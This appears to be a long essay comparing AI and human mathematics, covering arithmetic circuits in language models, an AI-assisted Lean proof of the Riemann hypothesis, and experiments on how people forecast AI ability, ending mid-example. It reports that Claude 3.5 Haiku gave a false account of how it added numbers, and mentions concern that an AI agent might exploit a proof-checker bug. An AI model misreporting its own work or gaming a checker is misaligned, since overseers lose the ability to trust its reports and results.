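In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models. They found a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than a general procedure or a store of memorised answers. This seems to contradict the spiral.

Their main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Several rules can pick out 158 together, even if none of them does so alone. For example, if one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those ending in 8, and a third raises those from 140 to 165, only 158 fits all three.

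About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for nearly all of the model's arithmetic, and 91 percent of them fitted a type of rule that the researchers had defined. When the researchers disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The model could still solve many of the covered sums because several rules apply to every sum. In Pythia, accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers disabled 25 neurons per layer that they had matched to a particular problem.

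The model's mistakes are the least human part of this account. A pupil who gets 226 − 68 wrong has often skipped a step, such as borrowing. The model had no such steps to skip, and it went wrong because its rules gave slightly too little support to the correct answer. It didn't lack rules for these problems, since on average more rules applied to them than to the problems it got right.

The two papers may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave that repeats every two numbers, and one that responds to a final 8 follows a wave that repeats every ten. Nikankin and colleagues regard such waves as only part of a more complicated mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one method among several, and their formula for GPT-J's most important neurons recovered only about three quarters of those neurons' performance. Whether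 to call the mechanism an algorithm is partly a matter of taste. The heuristics work for nearly all pairs of numbers, so it would be mechanistic chauvinism to dismiss them as guesswork because they are untidy.

Nikankin and colleagues warn that they sorted the neurons into categories that make sense to people, which may not be the ones the model uses. Models also differ from one another. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tracked how the answer to a sum such as 143 + 81 forms from layer to layer, and found that components divided up the tasks, except in models bad at arithmetic. A model that adds badly may therefore be organised differently from one that adds well, which is another reason not to speak of a single machine method.

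### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths operating at the same time. One path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, looking up 6 + 9 in what amounts to a memorised addition table to find that the answer ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

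In column addition, the carried 1 makes the tens digit 9 instead of 8. Haiku does not carry, and gets the 9 from its rough estimate of the sum. The estimate can be quite inaccurate and still give the right answer, because any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

Haiku also used the table entry for 6 + 9 in text that did not look like arithmetic, which a model that had only memorised sums from worksheets would not do. The entry was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation had begun at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. It was active again in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted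 year became 1998.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the calculation in this conversation too and found the same two paths, so the reply was false. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate training text in which people describe the school method. The model need not have been lying, because nothing indicates that it had access to its own method and concealed it.

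### How people add

The school method poorly describes how people calculate in their heads. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* gives three ways to solve 5 + 7: remembering the answer, counting on seven from 5, or splitting the problem into 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12. In *Give or Take*, a study of two-digit arithmetic, participants said they remembered the answer in about 63 percent of additions, counted in 24 percent and transformed the problem in 10 percent. Children's methods also vary. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, some pupils start with the units, as in the written method, while others break the problem up from left to right.

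People also have separate ways of handling rough and exact quantities. They can see at a glance that a bowl of 40 sweets holds more than a bowl of 20, but they have to count to tell 40 from 39. Psychologists call the first ability the approximate number sense, and infants have it before they learn any number words. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes brain scans in which parietal and frontal areas were more active when adults approximated an answer. Exact calculation relied more on other areas, including part of the left frontal lobe.

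Haiku's two paths therefore have a loose human counterpart. Someone who checks a bill by noticing that the total should be about 90 and must end in 5 deliberately combines the same two kinds of information. Haiku, however, works out both at once for an easy sum and never needs the carried digit. Its memorised table of single digits is even closer to what people have.

Psychologists still disagree about how adults solve even the smallest sums. The usual view is that they remember that 3 + 2 is 5. *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) argues that adults count so quickly that they mistake counting for remembering. Its main evidence is that answers take slightly longer as the numbers increase from 1 to 4, but larger numbers don't follow this pattern. Critics replied that competition between memories could explain the delays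 and that there was no real boundary at 4. *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020) responds that the critics found no boundary only because they left out sums to 9 and 10.

As in this dispute, researchers usually describe the model at the level of neurons and the person at the level of a procedure taught in school, which makes the comparison uneven. Haiku's immediate answer to 36 + 59 is more like an adult's immediate answer to 3 + 2, which nobody has explained neuron by neuron. Column addition on paper is more like a model's chain of thought, where the model can write down the carried digit and read it later. A model and a pupil who both write out a long sum may follow the same procedure but differ in how they produce each line.

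### False explanations by people

People, like Haiku, sometimes give false accounts of their own methods. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which participants confidently misreported what had influenced them. They concluded that people often have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. When asked for a reason, people offer a plausible cause, and they are right when it happens to be the real one.

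In one of the experiments, which Norman Maier ran in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Most said it had just occurred to them. A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Maier also gave some participants a useless hint, by twirling a weight on a cord, before the useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the other had helped.

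Nisbett and Wilson explain people's false self-reports similarly to how Lindsey and colleagues explain Haiku's. In both cases, one process produces the answer and another produces the explanation, drawing on common ideas about how such answers arise. A false self-report is therefore no evidence of a difference in kind.

The parallel has limits, since psychologists have disputed how widely Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion applies. People who have just deliberately carried a 1 can usually say so, because they had to keep that step consciously in mind. Haiku described this kind of procedure when it had used a different one. The closest human case would be an adult who answers 36 + 59 at once and, when asked how, recites the method from school.

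Whether the written steps produce the answer matters more for models that reason at length. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies found that models often bypass their written reasoning when giving a final answer, while others found that models calculate step by step through the text. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, but it can still mislead.

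### Mathematics in the brain

Arithmetic is a small part of mathematics, and brain scans give some idea of what people use for the rest. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics. The participants heard statements about mathematics, nature and history, and had four seconds to think before judging each one true, false or meaningless. One of the mathematical statements was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant".

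The mathematicians judged 63 percent of the mathematical statements and 65 percent of the general-knowledge statements correctly. The other academics did equally well on general knowledge but got 37 percent of the mathematics right, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The mathematicians used much the same network of parietal, temporal and frontal areas to think about algebra, analysis, geometry and topology. This network overlapped with areas that respond to numbers in people without mathematical training, but hardly at all with the areas involved in language and general knowledge. Easy mathematics activated the network more than hard general knowledge did, so difficulty did not explain the result.

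These brain areas seem to respond to mathematics from an early age. In *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026) followed children from preschool into the first years of school. They found that the basic network was in place before schooling and that schooling then refined it.

Language models learn mathematics from text, but this does not mean they calculate in words. Researchers found circles, ranges and tables of digits inside them. It therefore does not follow that models depend on language for mathematics while people do not. A closer parallel to the brain scans would be to disable a model's arithmetic circuits and check whether it can still use grammar correctly.

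The scans also show where brain activity is, not which steps a mathematician follows, and a four-second judgement is very different from months of work on a proof. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari says the study could not establish whether arithmetic lays the foundation for advanced mathematics or whether becoming a mathematician changes how a person does arithmetic.

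### From sums to proofs

Models and people use different methods for short sums, though the difference is smaller than the word "trigonometry" suggests. People don't report adding on several circles at once or combining hundreds of weak rules. But like models, they use memorised tables, treat rough size and exact digits separately, and can be mistaken about how they reached an answer. The comparison also doesn't cover what human neurons do during a quick sum, which might look just as odd.

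Most of the evidence comes from models that were small or several generations old by late 2026, and from numbers below 1,000. Larger models may have learned other methods. Lindsey and colleagues say their tools gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. They traced the steps in a simplified replacement for Haiku, then checked the main ones by intervening in Haiku itself. Even in the successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

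Much less is known about how a model finds a long proof. The sums in these experiments take a single pass through the network, while a proof can take many thousands of tokens, with false starts and changes of plan. The closest evidence about planning comes from rhymes. After a line that ended in "grab it", Haiku showed internal activity for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line, which then led to "rabbit" through a comparison to a starving animal. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. In a test on 25 poems, inserting a different planned word made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time. Mathematicians also work backwards from a goal, but a line of verse has only a few words, and the model's goal is a single word already in its vocabulary.

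Human discovery is poorly understood as well. Nisbett and Wilson quote Henri Poincaré, who recalled that an important idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, although nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared him for it. Jacques Hadamard reported that when a noise once woke him abruptly, he immediately saw the solution to a long-standing problem, in a direction he had not tried. Even if we had a complete trace of how a model found a proof, we would have no similarly detailed human record to compare it with.

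## Finished proofs by AI and by people

Finished proofs are easier to study than the thinking that led to them, because anyone can read them. Researchers can count a proof's words, steps and references, and mathematicians can say whether they learned anything from it.

### Euclid's propositions, proved again

Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BC, begins with definitions, five postulates and five common notions, such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Euclid then proves 465 propositions, each from what comes before it. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI models prove all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the whole book three times, and two stronger models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, once each. For every proposition, a separate copy of the model received the statement and the earlier results it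 could use, but not Euclid's proof. It then wrote a proof and listed everything it used.

The researchers compared these lists with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1. Suppose Heath cites propositions 4, 8 and 10, and a model cites propositions 4 and 8, a postulate and two definitions. Two of the six items are on both lists, so the similarity is 0.33.

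The reference lists from two Opus runs had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 for an Opus run and Heath. Much of this gap comes from the length of the lists. Heath gives about four references per proposition and Opus nearly eight, so even if Opus had cited everything that Heath did, their similarity would be only about 0.53. Two Opus runs have lists of similar length, so this limit hardly affects them.

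Most of the extra references are to basics. Definitions, postulates and common notions make up about 40 percent of Opus's references, or roughly three per proposition, but only 13 percent of Heath's, or roughly one for every two propositions. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up" and say that models do it instead of citing later, more established results. The models did tend to cite earlier propositions than Heath did, but Opus also cited more propositions, about 4.6 per proof to Heath's 3.5. A good part of the difference is therefore that the models wrote down what Heath left unsaid. Citing a common notion to justify "so these two sides are equal" is not a different way of reasoning from treating the step as obvious.

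The study's own sorting of the proofs supports this reading. An AI judge, whose verdicts two of the researchers partly checked, found that 5 percent of Opus's proofs had exactly Heath's references, another 68 percent followed his argument in more or less detail, and 27 percent took a different route. The two strongest models fell on either side of Opus. Fable took a different route in 7 percent of its proofs and Astra in 35 percent, which is a wide spread for a single AI style.

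In one case, Proposition 18 of Book V, the lists had nothing in common. In modern notation, the proposition is that if a:b equals c:d, then (a + b):b equals (c + d):d. For example, 2:3 equals 4:6, so 5:3 equals 10:6. Heath's proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier results about proportions. The AI proof is a direct one from Euclid's definition of equal ratios, which is based on comparing multiples of the quantities. Either proof would fit in a human textbook.

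The share of AI proofs that took a different route from Heath's rose from 10 percent for the propositions with his shortest proofs to 69 percent for those with his longest. Li and colleagues point out that a complicated proposition leaves more possible routes. This should apply to people as well, but the study cannot show whether it does, because Heath's text is its only human example. It compares three attempts by one model with one attempt by somebody else. A person who proved all 465 propositions three times would presumably also write proofs that were more like each other than like Euclid's. Fable's and Astra's lists were also closer to Opus's than to Heath's. That is better evidence of a shared style, but all three models had been told to record everything they used. A fairer test would give several mathematicians the same instruction and compare their lists with Heath's and with each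 other's.

Two points favour Li and colleagues. The *Elements* was almost certainly in the models' training data, which should have made their proofs more like Euclid's. And Astra's style, whatever its cause, hardly changed when the researchers told the model to prefer more advanced earlier propositions.

Li and colleagues also summarise earlier observational studies, which describe AI proofs as wordy, repetitive about small details, and inclined towards algebra and step-by-step procedure over geometry and structure. One of these studies, by Ding, found that AI focuses more on solving the problem and connecting different fields than on explaining the method. The evidence for wordiness is weaker than it looks, because the two papers cited for it describe specialised systems that write formal or symbolic proofs, which must include every step. On Euclid, Heath's proofs averaged 314 words, Opus's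 568 and Fable's 702. Astra's averaged only 375, although they contained more citations than any other model's.

Terence Tao writes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI prose often dwells on trivialities and hurries past the new idea, or else makes every step look equally easy. A human author's apology or unusually careful lemma shows readers where the difficulty is. Human proofs can be hard to read too. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered with notes he made when he was younger and very frustrated. He found struggling through such papers worthwhile because it taught him how Bourgain thought.

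### How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis works

Euclid's propositions already had proofs, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude shows what AI can produce when there is no human proof to follow.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) introduces as the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on. For s = 2 the sum is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying one factor for each prime number gives the same total, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann let s be a complex number, which is a point on a plane, and the function extends to every point except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points lie on the vertical line where the horizontal coordinate is ½.

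An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians already understood well. The estimate concerns a sum that measures how irregular the primes are. With a cutoff of 10, for example, each prime power n up to 10 (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9) contributes the natural logarithm of its prime, multiplied by 10/n − 1. So 4 contributes log 2 × 1.5, or about 1.04. The contributions add up to 9.11, while a smooth formula that takes no account of individual primes gives 7.25, a difference of 1.86.

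If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this difference always stays within about 0.046√y of 1.84. For y = 10, that limit is about 0.15, and the actual gap is 0.02. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the difference. A zero on the line adds a wave that grows like √y, while a zero with horizontal coordinate 0.7 would add one that grows like y to the power 0.7. When y is one million, √y is 1,000 and y to the power 0.7 is about 16,000.

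The hard estimate gives an upper bound, only slightly higher than √y, for certain combinations of such sums. The bound holds over stretches of numbers as long as the one from a million to a billion, and there are such stretches however far out one looks. A zero to the right of the line would produce a wave that exceeded the bound, so there are no zeros there. Zeros also come in mirror pairs (one at 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7), so there are none to the left either.

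### Stepanov's method and the chain of theta lifts

Alpöge describes the proof of the ceiling as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about how many solutions equations have in finite number systems. He built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times at 2. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at each solution, there are at most ten solutions.

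The repeats rely on calculus, because a polynomial that is zero three times at a point also has its first two derivatives equal to zero there. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so it was unclear how to use the same trick on the original hypothesis. The new proof instead uses theta lifts, operations that turn one very symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another. Each lift serves the same purpose as one more repeat. Claude suggested handling the primes up to X with a chain of about √X lifts, which is roughly a thousand when X is a million.

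Alpöge singled out the length of this chain as the one detail that would astonish his fellow mathematicians, but he also wondered what else the length could have been. The length therefore seems to be a surprising idea that people can follow, rather than one beyond their grasp.

The range of mathematics in the proof is more unusual than any single step. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (cited in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Few if any people know all of that well enough to use it on one problem, and Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the fields involved.

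But people invented all of those fields, and a person guided the work. Alpöge had a toy problem in which two ideas fitted together, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for the primes. After that, he says, Claude far outpaced him. He also suspects that some of the strange and unnecessary choices in the argument are his rather than Claude's.

### Seventeen million lines

Reading the 17 million lines of Lean at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The lines are spread over 175,187 files. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, has 8,322 files, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

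Nobody has to read most of this to know that the theorem is true. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* explains that two short files contain the whole claim and the others support it. Experts still had to check the statement and rule out hidden assumptions in the code and bugs in the checking program. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the theorem matches the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted, and that several checking programs accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

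The number of checkers matters because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that some people had begun to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, though he has not seen an agent do this without being asked. His own newly finished checker, which comes with a proof of its correctness, was among those that accepted the result.

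In his announcement, Alpöge jokingly put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, and other commentators repeated the figure. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later gave the real length as 60,000 pages and said he had made the text as long as he could because he found big numbers funny. The first theorem in this text was that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

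The Lean proof soon shrank as well. On 25 November Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a new version that proves the same five theorems, and checks by Rubinstein and others confirmed the result. The edition meant for reading has about 300,000 lines and a compact edition has about 76,000. It took five days to discover that more than 98 percent of the original was unnecessary.

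A shorter Lean file is still not an explanation. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical prose, with help from Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. The 22 November version has 265 pages and covers only the original zeta function. It reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it yet proves outright.

### Masullo's draft

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil (2026), the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a human attempt at the same problem in *Hurried Announcement*. Alessandro Masullo had worked on the 940-page draft without AI. It aims to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of functions like zeta. Vakil wrote that the Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying the draft for months and that it looked good so far. They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to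 polish it before announcing anything.

About eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems, found with the help of AI models. *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the situation on 25 November. Chapter 13, which should derive the conclusion, was only a placeholder. Masullo said that the draft was nowhere near ready to submit and that the last chapters still had many errors. The mathematical physicist John Baez thought the draft's approach was worth understanding even if it failed.

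The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, doubts that the draft will succeed, though he says he could be wrong. But in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), he does not take the AI reports of serious errors at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to mistakes that are easy to fix.

Masullo's 940-page draft does not yet prove anything about the zeros, so comparing it with the 60,000 machine-written pages does not show that people write shorter proofs. A finished version may not be purely human work either. Baez noticed that some AI agents that people had set to repair the draft's gaps switched halfway through to the argument by Alpöge and Claude.

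### OpenAI's proofs

Other AI results from 2026 came with written proofs. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for the flow of fluids such as water can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time. It published a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof, but Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof therefore guarantees the theorem but not the argument in the manuscript.

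On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results. Häggström counts 722 manuscripts, while Quanta Magazine counts 377 results and reports that most came from a single prompt. Alpöge, by contrast, spent months working with Claude. The term "AI proof" therefore covers both results produced by one request to a model and results of a specialist's long collaboration with one.

A better comparison comes from three results that Tao (2026) listed on the day of the Riemann announcement, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He ranks them by how "digested" they are, meaning how far people have turned a correct proof into one they understand and can use. All three relied heavily on AI, and Alpöge was an author of each. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came as a readable paper. A new Navier–Stokes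 proof came as a paper with a broadly clear strategy that still needs proper writing. The Riemann proof came only in Lean. AI involvement alone therefore cannot explain why one proof was readable and another was not. The length of the arguments and the work people had put into the writing probably explain more.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

Some philosophers deny that an unreadable proof solves the problem. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a valid chain of steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Until recently a proof was usually both, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first understanding the main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede say that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result gave an answer, but that it was not clear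 whether it gave a solution. They compare it to the answer 42, which a computer gives to the question of life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

De Toffoli and Duede apply the same standard to the Riemann proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They add that a proof is special because readers can in principle check it for themselves instead of taking someone's word for it. Unlike Searle, they are concerned with the reader's understanding, not the machine's.

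They grant that a Lean proof makes a theorem certain, and they say that an argument full of ideas but with gaps is at least as serious a problem. Their example is the geometer William Thurston. In 1993, two other mathematicians complained that he had announced a major theorem with incomplete proofs, and that this could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" for others.

Thurston replied in 1994 with the essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, which both sides now quote. He wrote that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that a smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one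 of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and then used a computer to show that no such map could contain any of them. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubt about the theorem and arose because people wanted to understand why it was true, which they could not learn from a long computer check.

The Riemann proof is still useful to mathematicians. They had already proved many theorems that assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis. For example, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers in 1976 that gives the right answer for every number if the hypothesis holds. These theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption, even though hardly anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. The proof also contains new ideas, such as the long chain of theta lifts, which specialists can study now that they know it works.

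Tao explains the same concern by dividing the process into stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and finally it enters the textbooks in its best form. AI has made finding and checking proofs much faster, so he expects correct proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them. His rule is that authors who cannot give a clear expert talk on a result should not publish it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

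This differs usefully from De Toffoli and Duede's account in that an incomplete proof can be completed later, and the stages show what remains to be done. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, explain why completing it is worthwhile. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but readers who understand the strategy can often repair it. They can also judge which parts were essential and whether the method might solve another problem. Lean has removed much of the need for repair, but it does not show where else a method could be used.

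Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He notes that a proof and its author's understanding used to be inseparable and are now "two quite different things". Because he believes that understanding is the goal of mathematics, he writes that the work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin.

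A reader of Calegari's blog answered Conrad with a human example, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are of whole numbers, and the classification is a complete list of them. The proof fills about 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that it was finished, but one part had a serious gap that wasn't filled until 2004. Mathematicians accept and use the theorem, although the blog reader says nobody understands the whole proof.

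This shows that people have accepted proofs that no one person can hold in mind. It does not fully answer Conrad, because each of the 15,000 pages had an author who understood it when writing it. Anyone puzzled by a lemma could write to its author. Alpöge can explain the origins and broad plan of the Riemann proof, but no human had read large parts of it when he released it.

### Unreadable AI, or unreadable first drafts?

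The proofs of the classification and the four-colour theorem are hard to read, even though they were written without language models. The Riemann proof was shortened quickly, which suggests that much of its length came from its being a first draft whose author had given up on making it readable. People also write first drafts full of detours, but they usually tidy them before anyone else sees them.

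People could not have written a first draft like this one, however. A human author has to keep track of the argument, which limits how long and disorderly the draft can become. A model working with Lean does not have this limit, because Lean accepts wasteful steps as readily as elegant ones. People used to come to understand a long proof by writing it, but when AI writes the proof, someone has to decide to do the work of understanding it separately. This changes how proofs are produced, but it does not mean that the arguments themselves are beyond people.

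Some proofs may never become readable. In 1997 another team reduced the four-colour theorem's list to 633 arrangements, still far too many to check by hand. The Riemann proof may be different, because its strategy fits into three steps and builds recognisably on earlier human work. Alpöge expects it to become much simpler. If specialists work on it for years and still cannot explain the hard estimate, that will be better evidence of a difference in kind than the size of the original file.

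AI models are already helping with that work, which makes the comparison harder. If Claude writes a clear account of its own proof, readers may learn as much from it as from a human paper. The Euclid study suggests that even a polished account by a model might still be identifiable, because it may cite definitions that a human author would leave unsaid. Researchers could test this by giving number theorists unsigned write-ups of similar length, some by people and some by models, and asking which are which.

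## Experiments on how people predict what AI can do

Most people who rely on a language model cannot inspect its circuits or check its proofs, so they have to guess from a few of its answers how it will do on the next problem. In several experiments, people made these guesses much as they would have about another person.

### Why people see a person in a machine

In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo give three causes of anthropomorphism. The first is that people know a great deal about other people, and this knowledge comes to mind easily when something looks or acts human. Giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to bring it to mind, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. The second is the wish to predict and understand things, which psychologists call effectance motivation. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces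 the term to work by White in 1959. The third is the wish for company.

A fluent mathematical explanation probably triggers the first two. Until recently only people wrote sentences like "we now apply the induction hypothesis", so readers associate them with teachers and colleagues, whose other abilities they know. Readers also want to predict whether the model's next answer will be right, and few have a better theory of how it works than the one they use for people. *Position* (2024), a paper against unscientific claims about artificial general intelligence, suggests that people interpret opaque technology through their own experience as humans. The wish for company should matter less to someone checking a proof, though it may matter to someone who chats with the same model every evening.

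### Forecasts about school mathematics

If people use their knowledge of other people in this way, they should expect problems that are hard for people to be hard for AI too. Harvard researchers Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this in *Human Learning about AI* with 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth grade to high school level, taken from TIMSS, an international school test. They gave the problems to adults online and defined each problem's difficulty as the percentage who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92.

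They then gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which in August 2023 ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for the average adult, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, a pattern none of the adults showed.

Other participants predicted these results and earned more for accurate predictions. One group of 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved each problem, and a group of 911 did the same for ChatGPT. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, the estimates fell by about 6.5 percentage points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance on the easiest problems and 65 percent on the hardest, so they expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

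Participants seem to have thought of ChatGPT much as they would of a person who is good at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of the first group who had the highest opinion of the people they were judging. These participants' forecasts fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as the forecasts for ChatGPT. The gentler slope for ChatGPT therefore need not mean that people only half believed it shared human difficulties.

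In the next part of the experiment, participants forecast ChatGPT's performance on one problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and revised their forecast. Among the problems they saw ChatGPT solve, adults had failed the hard ones 87 percent of the time and the easy ones 7 percent of the time. Difficulty affected the revisions more after a success than after a failure. Based on the estimated slopes, a success on a hard problem raised forecasts by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

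How wrong these beliefs were depends on the model. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested Google's Bard on the problems, and its accuracy fell by roughly 3 points for every 10 points of difficulty. Participants expected about the same decline for ChatGPT, although their forecasts would have been too high for Bard overall. They may also have expected a decline because hard problems often have more steps, and it is reasonable to expect any solver, human or not, to make more mistakes on a long problem.

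Another experiment avoids this second difficulty by varying how human a mistake looked. Dreyfuss and Raux recruited 905 people who had young children or were expecting a child, and showed them real exchanges with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions from a stock of vetted answers. Everyone saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. The useless answers shown to one group were misunderstandings that a person might plausibly have, while those shown to the other group were stranger. For example, when a user asked which brand of car seat to buy, the plausible mistake was advice on where to install the seat, and the strange one was a discussion of baby food brands.

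Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, but the strange ones lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more than the others did. Afterwards, 39 percent of the group that saw strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the other group. Only 1.3 percent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 percent of the second (about 15) went on to use Dewey, so the evidence about actual use is weaker. Dewey was mostly accurate, and its strange mistakes came from matching questions to the wrong stored answer.

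### One easy failure and one hard success

Judging a model by how hard problems are for people can lead a forecaster to overestimate or underestimate it. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of problems at every level of difficulty. The forecaster does not know this and thinks the model is equally likely to resemble a strong student or a weak one. The table gives the percentage of problems that each solves.

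| Problems | Strong student | Weak student | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99 | 90 | 70 |
| Medium | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 70 |

For a medium problem, the forecaster starts with the average of 80 and 60, which is 70 and happens to be right.

Then the model fails an easy problem. A strong student fails one 1 percent of the time and a weak student 10 percent, so the odds are now 10 to 1 that the model is weak. The forecast for a medium problem falls to (1 × 80 + 10 × 60)/11, or about 62 percent.

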